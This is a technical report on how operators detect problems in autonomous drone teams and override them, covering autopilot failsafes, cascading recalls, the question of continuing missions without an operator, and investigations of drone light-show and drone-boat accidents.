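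The condition at the start of this section is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because a command can arrive inside the window and still be wrong. The experts' patience also suits a tunnel robot better than a drone. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time. An operator can wait when a robot is against a wall, since it can stay there, but not when two drones are converging.

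The study included only five experts. Its main statistical test also seems to treat each person's four missions as independent, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Most participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to request help. This would suit a drone that can detect its own problem, such as a failing motor, but a drone that has misidentified a ball as a hiker would not request help because it would not detect the error.

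### Noticing that a drone needs help

Most of these experiments tell people to look for trouble, but an operator on a real mission first has to notice it among many ordinary events. Hunt and colleagues tested one part of this task online with 34 people, who watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour.

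Changing the number of drones by two or four between clips barely affected accuracy, but people reported a somewhat higher workload after a small decrease than when the number had stayed the same. Accuracy fell when eight or more drones were added, which could matter in the valley if the relay on the ridge recovers and eight missing drones reappear on the map together. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones gradually, and using large changes to "shock" operators out of leftover workload. The second idea looks risky for a live mission, since some participants found large jumps disorienting. Hunt and colleagues report these patterns without significance tests, and real software would normally flag a missing drone automatically.

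Alerts can shorten detection, but earlier alerts are more often false. An alarm that sounds when two drones are 60 metres apart gives the operator 15 seconds, but many drones that come that close will turn away anyway. An alarm at 25 metres would rarely be false but would nearly always come too late for a person to act. If false alarms are common, the operator has to check whether each alarm is real, so time saved on detecting a problem is spent on understanding it. The missed signals in the Valkyrie course show how quickly alerts can pile up with only three drones.

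Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested how much explanation a drone's alert should include. They showed 90-second recordings of missions to 78 online workers without drone experience, who watched one each, and to seven people with experience, who watched all five. When two drones reported events at the same time, 64% of the online workers understood both with short explanations, and 48% with detailed ones. With around sixteen workers per recording, that gap is two or three people, but it fits the most common complaint, that things happened too fast.

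The workers also checked less when more was happening. With one event, more than 80% viewed the drone's video to check the report, or wanted to. With two events, only about 20% viewed both videos. Even among the seven experts, five accepted a false report in a recording where a drone mistook an object for a person.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people trust the drones too much. The study cannot really separate this effect from ordinary trust in automation, because every recording contained some kind of explanation. It does show that a well-worded explanation for a wrong action can leave an operator with no wish to override it. A direct request worked better. When a drone with a mechanical failure displayed a blinking request for manual control, six of the seven experts noticed and said they would have taken over.

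A calm mission can leave an operator less able to intervene than a moderately busy one. The experts in the NASA study worried about boredom and complacency as well as overload, and Hunt and colleagues note that too little work may reduce vigilance. If forty uneventful minutes lengthen the valley operator's detection time from 2 to 10 seconds, the total time for the two converging drones rises to 17.5 seconds and the minimum distance to 70 metres.

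The OFFSET data contain no cases of underload, but they are poor evidence that boredom is harmless. The commanders were running demanding exercises, and adding an average for visual workload raised every score, which made low scores less likely. A proper test would have people monitor a drone team that needs nothing from them for an hour or two, then cause a fault and measure how long they take to stop the right drone.

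### What better displays leave out

Designers often respond to these problems by improving the screen, with good reason. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a competition entry in which one person supervised a fleet of underground robots. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, but seemingly small improvements to the interface then reduced it drastically. In OFFSET, Adams credits symbols that show a vehicle's status at a glance and a display that leaves out whatever the commander does not currently need.

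But a display can only speed up detecting, understanding and perhaps deciding. It doesn't shorten the radio delay or the time the drone needs to move. And if the interface lacks the command the operator needs, as it could with the climbers at the cliff, the operator can't complete the sending step at all.

The underground team had a version of this problem in its first field deployment, when the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting objects in the wrong place or as the wrong type. The developers had planned for very little human involvement and had built a rigid process for sending those reports to the competition's command post. Noticing an error helped only if someone could correct the report before it went out.

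In the NASA study, the experts gave median ratings of 6 out of 7 for both the time available and the expected workload, and 5.5 for overall human control. They asked for more information about batteries, weather and other traffic, and for commands the design did not offer, including emergency landings, a stop-and-hover order, and changes of speed and altitude. One expert said that "if I'm unable to affect the outcome, then I have no meaningful control".

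An interface test should therefore record more than whether operators understood the situation. For each hazard, testers could note when the operator first noticed it, which command the operator wanted, whether the interface offered that command and, if so, when the drone finished carrying it out. If operators reliably name the right command but the interface does not offer it, the designers need to add it before they do more work on the display.

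## How a team abandons its mission without a human decision

A fallback is for when nobody can command the drone or there is no time to ask. It often saves the aircraft, but in a team, one fault can send every drone home.

### The fallback on a single drone

Autopilot manuals call a fallback a failsafe. Each one has a trigger, a timer, an action and a condition for resuming. Suppose drone 7 uses the ArduPilot autopilot and loses contact with the ground station. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* describes what follows:

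1. *Trigger:* the ground station's heartbeat, a short message that it sends regularly, stops arriving.
2. *Timer:* the autopilot waits five seconds by default, in case the link recovers.
3. *Action:* the drone returns to its launch point, lands or does nothing, depending on its settings. If a drone set to return has no usable GPS position, it lands.
4. *Resuming:* even if the link recovers, the drone stays in the fallback until someone changes its flight mode.

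According to the PX4 autopilot's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, most of its fallbacks begin with a hold, a pause that gives the user time to notice the problem and override the fallback. To do so, the user has to switch flight modes, because moving the control sticks during the hold has no effect.

PX4 treats other triggers in similar ways:

| Trigger | What sets it off | Possible actions | If the problem clears |
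|---|---|---|---|
| Low battery | The remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get home | Return | The return continues |
| Position error | Too few satellite receivers work, or two of them disagree | Warn, return, land or end the flight | The mission resumes during the initial hold, but not after a return or landing has started |
| Boundary breach | The drone crosses its geofence | Warn, hold, return, land or end the flight | After a hold, the user can switch modes to take over |

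If several triggers occur together, PX4 takes the most severe action, and it treats landing as more severe than returning. If a lost link triggers a return and a position error triggers a landing, the drone therefore lands where it is, even over water.

A shorter timer limits how long the drone flies unsupervised but makes it more likely that a brief dropout will end the mission. In an archived operator manual from DroneUp, a US drone-delivery company, the aircraft starts for home five seconds after its autopilot loses contact with the onboard computer. Lamprecht's *Uncrew C2 Loss*, a draft page of the same manual, gives a wait of 45 seconds after the connection to the control server is lost. A drone that kept flying at 10 metres a second would cover 50 metres in five seconds and 450 metres in 45 seconds.

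### When one trigger recalls everyone

If each drone in a team has only its own fallback, a fault on drone 7 sends only drone 7 home. A team controller can also treat one drone's trigger as a reason to recall the whole team. This can be sensible because if drone 7 measures wind above its limit, the others will probably meet the same wind soon. But each extra drone is another possible source of false alarms that recall the whole team.

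Suppose that 50 drones are searching and each has a 1% chance of a false trigger during the mission, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them recalls the team by mistake is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395

or about 39%. A fault that would spoil one flight in a hundred for a single drone spoils about two missions in five for the team. To keep false recalls down to 1% of missions, each drone could have a false trigger in only about one mission in 5,000.

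The designer could instead require triggers from three different drones. The chance of a false recall is then 1 minus the chances of exactly zero, one and two triggers:

1 − 0.6050 − 0.3056 − 0.0756 = 0.0138

or about 1.4%. The price is a later response to real danger. If a storm reaches another drone every 20 seconds, the team turns back 40 seconds later than it would have with a single trigger. The recall may also never come. Suppose only four drones are close enough to the storm to measure it, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. At least one of them detects it 99.99% of the time, but at least three do so only about 95% of the time.

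Both calculations assume that the drones fail independently, which is often untrue. Suppose each of five radio relays serves ten of the 50 drones, and relay dropouts cause all false triggers. Each drone still has a 1% chance of a false trigger, but the triggers come in groups of ten. In the extreme case, a single cause such as wind or jamming affects all 50 drones at once.

| Source of the false triggers | False recalls if one trigger is enough | False recalls if three are needed |
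|---|---|---|
| Independent faults on 50 drones | 39% | 1.4% |
| Dropouts of five relays | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| One cause affecting all 50 drones | 1% | 1% |

Waiting for three triggers gives no protection when drones share relays, because a single dropout produces ten triggers. Requiring triggers from drones on different relays would be better, but it would not help against a jammer that covers the valley. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) warns that even one disrupted link in a swarm can cascade into a loss of communication across the network.

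Software is another shared cause of failure, since all 50 drones probably run the same autopilot. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs, which would be expensive for a drone team.

Under jamming, every drone has correctly detected that its link is gone, so it is also misleading to call the triggers false. Counting more drones therefore cannot settle whether the search should end.

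### Handing over tasks until the reserve is gone

Passing a lost drone's task to another drone normally keeps a mission going. *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems* (2026) used 10,000 simulations to test a strategy of redeploying aircraft. The mission succeeded 72% of the time with one aircraft, 91% with two and 99.8% with five. These rates are close to 1 − 0.28ᴺ, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds if each fails 28% of the time. Extra aircraft would probably help much less if a jammer stopped several at once.

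Handovers also use battery. Suppose each of the twelve drones in the valley must land within 25 minutes. Its sector is 3 minutes from the launch point and takes 15 minutes to search, so a normal flight lasts 21 minutes and leaves 4 minutes in reserve. Flying to another sector uses 1 of those minutes, which leaves each drone 3 minutes to help search there.

| Drones lost at the start | Searching to hand over | Extra searching the others can do |
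|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 11 × 3 = 33 minutes |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 10 × 3 = 30 minutes |
| 3 | 45 minutes | 9 × 3 = 27 minutes |

Losing one drone uses up the whole reserve of five others, and losing two uses up every remaining drone's reserve. If a third is lost, 18 minutes of searching remain undone when the other nine drones reach their battery limits and fly home. Each handover is reasonable, and no person decides to stop the search. If the screen displayed the team's remaining reserve, the operator could choose after the second loss which sector to give up if another drone failed.

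The rule for handing over tasks can make such chains more likely. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a search-and-rescue swarm that reassigns tasks whenever a drone reports that it is less than fully healthy. Low battery voltage alone counts as "degraded". Late in a flight, several drones could therefore try to hand over their tasks at the same time, with few healthy neighbours left to take them.

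Even without a fault, identical drones that take off together run low on battery at about the same time. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* suggests triggering the failsafe at 20% of the battery's capacity, and twelve drones with the same workload would all reach that level within a short time. Staggering the take-offs would spread out the returns, but the search would start more slowly.

### Twelve drones and one landing place

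A return that is safe for one drone can be dangerous for a team of twelve, because the drones may have to wait for each other to land. PX4's battery check estimates how long a drone needs to fly home, including climb, descent and landing, and adds a safety margin. Any waiting time has to fit within that margin. If each of the nine drones in the last example occupies the landing place for 30 seconds, the ninth has to wait 4 minutes, which equals the reserve it used to help with the search.

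The drones can also collide on the way back. If they are all set to the same return height, they converge on the launch point at the same altitude. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) notes that aviation's main collision-avoidance systems are designed to keep aircraft far apart, whereas swarm members often have to fly close together. The paper's own method prevented all collisions in outdoor tests with eight drones, despite gusts and GPS noise. This is encouraging for small teams, but the tests do not show how well the method would work with fifty drones above one landing site.

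Different fallbacks can also conflict. If drone 7 lands because of a position error while drone 8 returns on a low battery, one may descend through the other's path. Park, Mok and Au (2026), in *Robust Evacuation for Multi-Drone Failure in Drone Light Shows*, explain that a base station cannot reliably predict the path of a drone in such a fallback, and that a falling drone in a dense formation can start a chain of collisions. They trained a neural network to estimate where failing drones will go, so that the remaining drones can move out of the way. Their preliminary experiments used simulated failures, in a simulator calibrated with real drone data.

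Light show designers know in advance where every drone will be, so they can plan returns before the show. Skybrush's *Plan collective RTH* describes software that calculates collision-free returns for the whole fleet at regular points on the show's timeline. More frequent points shorten the wait before a return can begin but take longer to calculate. The operator of a search team cannot prepare in the same way, because the drones' positions depend on what they find. The team controller would have to calculate the routes during the flight, so this method fails if the team is returning because the controller has failed. Assigning each drone its own return height and landing spot before take-off is cruder, but does not require a working team controller during the flight.

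### Why the operator may be unable to reverse it

PX4's initial hold gives the user time to intervene, but the user can't do so from the ground station if the link to it has failed. A pilot with a separate handheld controller might still reach one drone at a time.

A fallback can also override the operator. PX4's version 2.0 code allows an inner and an outer boundary, each with its own action. An operator can take over after a drone crosses the inner boundary, but if it then crosses the outer one, PX4 still carries out the more severe of the two actions. This is reasonable because people may live just beyond the outer boundary, but an operator could lose command of drone 7 while steering it around a helicopter.

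Sometimes the link works and the operator has authority, but there is no command to resume the mission. When the link to a DroneUp aircraft returns, the manual's steps are to select "Pause" and then "Return to Home". Skybrush's fleet return "cannot be cancelled or suspended" once it starts, according to *Collective RTH*, although the operator can switch to an ordinary return or a landing at their own risk. Neither alternative continues the show. Operators can suspend and resume a Skybrush show, according to *Feature highlights*, so an operator who only needs a pause has to choose that command instead of the fleet return.

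With ArduPilot, the operator can retake control of a drone by changing its flight mode, but doing this one drone at a time is slow. Suppose the relay on the ridge starts working again just as the twelve drones turn for home. If the operator needs ten seconds per drone, the last one gets its order after two minutes. By then, in the battery example, it would be two-thirds of the way back.

Resuming automatically would also be a poor solution, because an unreliable link could send the drones back and forth until their batteries were low, and a helicopter might have entered the valley in the meantime. A better command would check each drone's battery and task, show the operator which drones can continue, and restart those together. It would also remove the uncertainty on the Valkyrie course about whether a drone would continue its task.

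### A team that continues when it should stop

The opposite failure, in which drones continue a mission when a fallback should have stopped them, is harder to notice because they appear to be working normally. ArduPilot's lost-link fallback stays inactive if no ground station ever connected, and users can also set it to ignore a lost ground station during an automatic mission. PX4's return based on remaining flight time never triggers if the autopilot has no estimate of that time, for example because nobody entered the battery capacity, which is unset by default. PX4 gives no warning when this happens. The ordinary battery-level fallback still applies, but it doesn't account for the drone's distance from home.

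ArduPilot handles one such mistake more safely. If a user enters an invalid value for the lost-link action, the drone returns when it loses the link.

A heartbeat can also come from a program other than the team controller. In the earlier helicopter example, the team controller froze after sending its last tasks. If a separate program on the same ground station still sends heartbeats, all twelve autopilots register a healthy link and none starts a fallback, because the heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. It would be more useful if it depended on the team controller finishing its work, for example by including the time of the last command the controller processed.

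The design by Giacomossi and colleagues has a related weakness. Each drone returns to base if it stops receiving a valid heartbeat from the swarm's own network. Taken literally, this rule would not send the drones back if they could still reach one another but had all lost contact with the operator. Drones in a team therefore need to monitor contact with the other drones and contact with a person separately.

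### Whether to go on without the operator

Someone has to choose what a fallback should do, even if it works perfectly. The main dispute is whether a team that has lost its operator should continue its mission or end it.

DARPA's CODE programme is the best-known demonstration of a drone team continuing its mission without live human direction. *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (DARPA, 2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests in Arizona with up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. The aircraft started under a mission commander. When communications were degraded or denied, they continued on their own, following the intent of the mission plan. They searched for and engaged simulated targets, including some that appeared only during the mission.

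DARPA (2019) reports that six Tigershark drones and as many as 14 virtual aircraft carried out their objectives at CODE's final demonstration in February 2019, even with communications offline and GPS unavailable. Before CODE, an aircraft that lost contact with its operator reverted to its last programmed mission. With CODE, the aircraft could also share information and change their plans together.

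The military case for letting a team continue its mission after it loses the link is strong, because an opponent could otherwise defeat the team with a jammer. In civilian use, a failed relay is a poor reason to stop looking for an injured hiker when the drones can still search and store their pictures.

The CODE announcements give no success rates and no count of wrong decisions. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft meant to use the software, and the threats they faced were virtual. The tests are good evidence that a team can keep working through a blackout, but they provide little evidence of how often it would do something its commander would have stopped.

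That matters most for targets that appeared during the mission. According to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), CODE aircraft were to engage targets under established rules of engagement and the supervision of one human commander. During a blackout, the commander can't supervise, so the aircraft have only the rules to follow. People who accept this arrangement believe that a commander can judge a type of target in advance. Opponents can reply that the commander has to see the particular target, because the rules may not cover a situation such as a bus stopping beside it.

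Giacomossi and colleagues favor having a drone that loses contact stop its mission and return home while healthy drones take over its tasks. Their work is conceptual and includes no flight tests. The wider argument for stopping is that nobody can move the team away from a helicopter or correct a drone that has misidentified something while the link is down. Returning along a known route limits what can go wrong.

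Their hazard table also shows how much this position depends on the value placed on the mission. It rates failure to detect the search target as "minor" and allows it up to once in 1,000 flight hours. It rates the uncontrolled crash of one drone as "hazardous" and allows it up to once in 10 million. These ratings are not surprising, because aviation severity scales mainly concern harm caused by aircraft. However, Johnson and colleagues count an unfinished mission as a hazard that can lead to deaths. An analyst who rates failure to find the missing hiker as minor will nearly always prefer to bring the drones home.

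Stopping is also risky because the flight home is unsupervised too. Sun, Hu and Ye (2025), in *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, study when a system that may be defective should abort. Aborting takes time, and the system can fail on the way back. They prove that, in their model, aborting is never worthwhile after a certain point in the mission. They also find that always aborting once a defect is certain cannot be the best policy, probably because a badly damaged aircraft may be no more likely to reach home than to finish. Their model treats a mission as either a complete success or a failure. It fits a delivery better than a search, where searching half a valley is still useful and every drone has to fly home anyway.

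Whether a team should keep flying without an operator can depend on who is below. In an invented example, twelve drones continue for 15 minutes, a total of 3 flight hours, and drones of this type crash once in 1,000 hours. The chance of a crash is about 0.3%. If a falling drone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting someone in the woods, the risk to people is about 3 in 100 million. Over a crowd, where the chance might be 1 in 10, the risk is about 3 in 10,000. This leaves out the risk of the flight home. If 15 more minutes gave even a 1% better chance of finding a missing hiker alive, continuing over the woods would be easy to justify, but filming a festival would not justify the same flight over a crowd.

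The choice also need not be the same for everything the team does. One reasonable set of rules would be:

| Task | After losing the operator |
|---|---|
| Camera search over empty woodland | Continue for a fixed time, then return |
| Filming near a crowd | Move away from people along a route chosen before take-off, then land |
| Armed mission | Continue flying and observing, but start no new attack |

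CODE's tests went further than the last row, since the aircraft engaged new targets without live direction. A military that wants this has to accept that nobody can call off an attack that begins during the blackout. For unarmed teams, a fixed time limit eases much of the dispute. It also helps the operator, who can still phone others after losing contact with the drones. If the valley team always continues for ten minutes and then returns at known heights, the operator can tell the helicopter crew when and where to expect it.

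## What drone-team accidents and failed exercises show

The best-documented drone-team accidents happened at light shows, where a pilot launches hundreds of small drones that form pictures in the sky. Designers plan every path beforehand, and each drone follows its own uploaded list of timed waypoints. No drone takes over another's task, and no planner replaces the pilot's order with its own, so light shows are weak evidence about teams that plan for themselves. They are better evidence about the other steps in an override, since the pilot still has to notice trouble, choose a command and get it to hundreds of aircraft.

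### Melbourne Docklands, July 2023

On the evening of 14 July 2023, a pilot launched 500 drones from a wharf in Melbourne's Docklands for a show over the harbour. Within three minutes, the ground station had lost its connection to almost 400 of them. Nobody was hurt, but 427 drones went into the water, and divers recovered 236 of them. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) reconstructs the flight from drone logs, security cameras and a recording of the pilot's screen that includes the crew's conversation.

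Each drone weighed 725 grams and had a published wind limit of 8 metres per second. The drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so they stayed safe only if each was in the right place at the right time.

From the laptop, the pilot could order one drone or the whole swarm to hold position, return to the launch point or land directly below. The crew could also use a handheld controller to fly drones manually or stop their motors, but only after someone had linked it to those drones. Landing over the harbour meant losing the drones, and according to the ATSB, returning the whole swarm was likely to cause multiple collisions. The operator's manual nevertheless listed a group return or landing as a general response to emergencies. Holding position seemed the least harmful choice, but it works only if the motors are strong enough to keep the drone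 in place.

| Time | What happened | What the pilot ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | A ten-second countdown begins | Launch |
| 18:30:36 | The pilot notices drones circling instead of holding their positions | Nothing |
| 18:30:42 | The copilot reports more than 50 position errors | Nothing |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically sets off for the show area, after about 120 drones have shown errors | Nothing |
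| 18:31:33 | The pilot sees drones at the top falling into others | Nothing |
| 18:31:36 | The copilot suggests pausing the show | Nothing yet |
| 18:31:43 | The command fails because the pilot has not selected any drones | Hold |
| 18:31:48 | The command reaches every connected drone, and the first autopilot failure appears | Hold, again |
| 18:32:24 | The copilot has control of a drone that has flown away | Motors off for that drone |
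| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses almost 400 drones | Return, for individual drones |

The faulty selection caused a five-second delay, but 67 seconds had already passed between the pilot's first remark about circling drones and the first attempt at a hold. At 18:31:05, the pilot warned people nearby that drones might fall on them, but the swarm still set off on schedule six seconds later.

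### Whether an earlier hold would have worked

The ATSB does not assess an earlier hold, but its wind figures allow a rough assessment. The ground station displayed the strongest wind affecting any drone in the swarm, which was 9.9 metres per second shortly after take-off, 8.3 when the swarm set off and 18.5 forty seconds later.

During the half-minute above the launch site, the wind was only slightly over the limit and about three-quarters of the drones had shown no error. Most of them could probably have held their positions. A drone of this type can hover for up to 26 minutes on one battery, though surely less in strong wind, so a hold then would have given the pilot some minutes to bring the swarm down in small groups. The chance to intervene ended at some point after 18:31:11, as the drones climbed into stronger wind. By the time the hold came at 18:31:48, the wind was about twice the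 limit and it was too late for most of them.

After that, the drones received the order but could not carry it out. The manufacturer, Damoda, found that they had tilted steeply and run their motors at full power but did not have enough lift, so they sank into the harbour. When the connection dropped, the pilot's screen still marked most of them "L", for the hold. This was the correct mode, but the screen did not show that the drones were coming down.

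The ATSB report is not quite consistent about why the drones descended. Its summary attributes most of the descents to automatic fallbacks, but its account of the recorded data has most drones in the hold that the pilot had ordered. This matters because better settings can change what a drone does in a fallback but would not help one whose motors lacked power. Damoda had an obvious interest in blaming the weather, but the screen recording supports its account.

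The lost connection probably made little difference to drones that were already sinking, and many may have dropped off the network because they hit the water. But the pilot could no longer command the disconnected drones. When the copilot asked whether they could land the drones, the pilot answered that they were offline and could not be selected. Seven of the drones that stayed connected were still trying to perform the show, presumably because the hold command had never reached them, and the pilot sent them home.

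Whether this was a loss of controllability depends on what counts as a safe state. By the time of the second hold, no command could have kept most of the drones out of the water. But boats had cleared the harbour for the show, so people nearby were in much less danger than the equipment.

The zone closed to the public was an estimated 47 to 54 metres wide on one side, where the rules required at least 70, and in the wind that the drones actually met, it would have had to exceed 100 metres. The pilot had also raised the top of the show to 126 metres, above the permitted 120, to clear a boat's mast. The ATSB did not find that any of this caused the accident. These limits still matter when an operator commands a drone's motors to stop, because a strong wind carries a falling drone farther.

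### A wind reading nobody knew about

The pilot's screen showed the wind speed in the upper right corner throughout the flight. A software update had added this display a few months earlier. Neither pilot knew it was there, since the operator had given no formal training on the new version, and the software produced no sound or warning when the wind passed the limit. Both pilots told investigators that they would have ended the show if they had known.

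The crew did get a different kind of warning from dozens of position errors, which showed that drones were out of place but not why. They had a reason to wait, because the manual instructed pilots to monitor such errors and intervene only if a drone kept moving farther from its planned position.

The ATSB classed the missing alert as a factor that increased risk, not as a cause of the accident. It reasoned that an alert would have had to make the crew aware of both the readout and the excessive wind, and that nobody could test whether a nonexistent alert would have done so. That seems overcautious, because a message reading "Wind above limit" would have made sense to a pilot who had never noticed the number in the corner, and the same software already used pop-up messages for commands that failed to reach the drones. The ATSB did recommend that Damoda add an alert, and compared it to the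 stall warnings that airliners have in addition to an airspeed indicator. Damoda was considering an update, according to the ATSB's news release on the report, *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting*.

### Why the pilot launched at all

The best time to stop the show was before take-off. At 18:17 the crew measured a wind speed of 7 metres per second at ground level, and the pilot pointed out that the wind would be stronger higher up. The operator's wind plan allowed the crew to send up a single drone to check. Neither pilot knew about this option, which the operator had added five weeks earlier to an attachment that the checklists did not mention. The ATSB considers it highly likely that a test drone would have met the same conditions as the swarm.

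Moving the show away from the mast took 18 of the last 30 minutes because the pilot had never done it before and needed help by phone. The harbour was closed for only 15 minutes, so a delay meant cancelling. The client was waiting for a decision, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. The copilot thought conditions were good enough and, as the company's chief remote pilot, had more authority there than the pilot in command. The last item on the checklist was the pilot's confidence. The pilot answered "terrified" and launched about a minute later.

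On paper, this pilot had full authority to cancel the show or stop it in the air. That authority is part of the override path, and a designer who checked only the radio and the software would have found nothing wrong with the path.

Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority had approved the operator and certain named pilots to fly more than one drone at a time. As the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes it, the approval set no upper limit. The operator's training began with a single drone and ended with a demonstration flight of 1,050. The pilot had about six hours of experience with this type of drone, from 32 training flights and shows.

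The ATSB describes training in how set-up and crewing change as the swarm grows, but does not mention practice in stopping a failing swarm. The emergency procedure for an autopilot failure was to order that drone home and, if this did not work, fly it back by hand. The pilot had never seen more than one such failure at a time, but at 18:32:15 there were ten.

The operator has since introduced test flights to measure the wind, required two CASA-approved pilots at every show, and added several go/no-go points during the launch. The go/no-go points come closest to addressing the missed half-minute, provided that one falls while the swarm is still above the launch site and the drones stay there until the pilot confirms.

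### Orlando, December 2024

The drone show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024 used 500 drones in calm weather. Several collided soon after take-off. One flew towards the audience and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first described what happened in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. Shortly before the show, about five drones were not accepting their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi network, restarted the whole fleet, took two drones out of the show and began the countdown. The drones should have risen in even layers but did not. The crew had never sent the launch file, which contained the final flight paths.

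The final report followed in September 2026. According to *NTSB* (2026), an account of the report by the local television station WFTV, the probable cause was the pilot's failure to centre the show over the spot where the drones stood. The centre was about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, some of which crossed during take-off. WFTV does not mention the unsent launch file, so its part in the accident is unclear.

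When the show's crew adjusted the centre, the change reached 498 of the 500 drones, and the other two flew to positions that did not match the rest. A high success rate on the screen can hide such exceptions.

The pilot had also entered the show's heading wrongly, by about 7 degrees. WFTV reports that this moved the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators. Such a small angle can have so large an effect because the error grows with distance from the point of rotation. At *r* metres from that point, a 7-degree turn moves a drone by

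2 × *r* × sin(3.5°) ≈ 0.122 × *r*

which comes to 18 metres at a distance of about 147 metres.

The geofence should have limited the damage, but it had two faults. Twelve days before the show, the company had reduced the buffer around its flight paths from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot's laptop still had the old value, so a drone could stray 4 metres farther before reaching the boundary. More seriously, according to the preliminary report, the same 7-degree error placed the fence too close to the audience. If the fence turns with the show, a wrong heading moves both the drones and the fence, and a drone can fly much too close to the crowd without crossing the boundary.

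### What the Orlando pilot could still do

After the collisions, the pilot could pause the show, try to recover the drones in the air, or let the programme run. The pilot watched the remaining drones, checked their data on the ground station and let the programme run. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, continuing was the safest choice because of the several steps needed to pause, the recovery of the drones and their planned paths. The rest of the fleet finished the show and landed without another accident.

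That outcome does not show whether the decision was right. Pausing might have left drones blocking one another's paths, and the pilot knew the programme would at least bring them home. But continuing kept several hundred drones, each weighing about a kilogram, flying closer to the crowd than planned, minutes after some had fallen. A quick, well-tested pause would have made the choice much easier.

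Pausing would probably not have protected the boy unless the pilot had done it before the collision that sent the drone towards him, because a drone with a broken propeller may be unable to carry out any command. The preliminary report does not give the time between the first collision and the injury, so the time available to intervene cannot be calculated as it was for Docklands. The uneven layers at lift-off were the last clear sign of trouble before the drones began to hit one another, and acting on it would have required a stop command that worked within seconds.

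The operator, Sky Elements, proposed allowing more time on site, having a senior pilot verify that the crew had completed every step, and giving its pilots more training. These changes make setup errors less likely, but they don't give the pilot a faster way to stop a show that has started to go wrong.

### Sydney, May 2026

On 25 May 2026, during a show of up to 1,000 drones at the Vivid Sydney festival, some drones lost accurate information about their position. According to the operator, the pilots used a stop command early. Clarke (2026), in *Nearly 100 drones crash into Sydney Harbour as light show malfunctions*, reports that 89 drones came down in the water around Cockle Bay. Nobody reported an injury.

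The operator, Skymagic, blamed an unforeseen change in radio frequency after take-off. According to its statement, quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, the affected drones began landing automatically. The pilots immediately sent a stop command, which kept the fleet hovering, then assessed the situation and ordered the unaffected drones home.

If the Sydney fleet had its full 1,000 drones, it lost about 9%, compared with 85% at Docklands. The pilots' speed may explain some of the difference. The type of fault explains at least as much, because most of the Sydney drones still had an accurate position and enough power to hover, while the wind at Docklands affected nearly the whole swarm. The Docklands account also comes from an independent investigation, whereas the Sydney account is Skymagic's description of its own conduct. The ATSB was gathering information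 on the Sydney accident at the time, and Skymagic's statement does not give the time between the first landing and the stop command.

The drones that fell may have gone through two fallbacks in a row. In a statement quoted in Zakon.kz's *Десятки дронов рухнули на глазах у зрителей во время шоу в Сиднее* (2026), Skymagic said that some drones reached the geofence during their emergency landing and switched themselves off. If a drone is landing because its position estimate is poor, its estimate of where the geofence lies relative to it may also be wrong. If these drones used the same position data to decide when to land and when to switch off, some could have stopped their motors well inside the boundary, or crossed it without stopping.

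Skymagic maintained that no drone left the safety area. A worker at the harbour told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he heard drones smash onto a concrete marina perhaps 10 to 20 metres away. Both accounts can be true if the safety area included the marina.

### Drone boats off California

Military exercises are closer to the main problem because their vehicles often plan for themselves, but public accounts give little detail. Jeans, reporting for Reuters, writes that a drone boat stalled unexpectedly during a US Navy test off California in July 2025. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat from the side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea.

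A few weeks earlier, in another test, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, and its captain went into the water and was rescued. Reuters, citing one unnamed person, attributes both accidents to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment.

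If the explanation is correct, the fault was at the interface between two layers of control, roughly where a team controller connects to a vehicle controller. The comparison with aircraft is limited because a boat that loses power floats, so its crew has time to repair it, while a multirotor falls. The collision is relevant to drones in one respect, since a vehicle that has stopped safely is still an obstacle to the others, and they need a signal that it has stopped.

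### How the cases differ

An operator's override can fail because the system has no path for it, because that path breaks, or because the operator acts too late. Real cases fit these categories only loosely.

| Case | State of the override path | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Docklands | A group hold existed and reached the connected drones, most of which could no longer obey it | Used too late |
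| Orlando | A pause existed, but the pilot considered it riskier than continuing | No quick, safe path |
| Sydney | The stop command held most of the fleet, according to the operator | None for most drones; the others were already landing |
| California boats | Onboard and external software apparently stopped communicating properly | Possibly a broken path |

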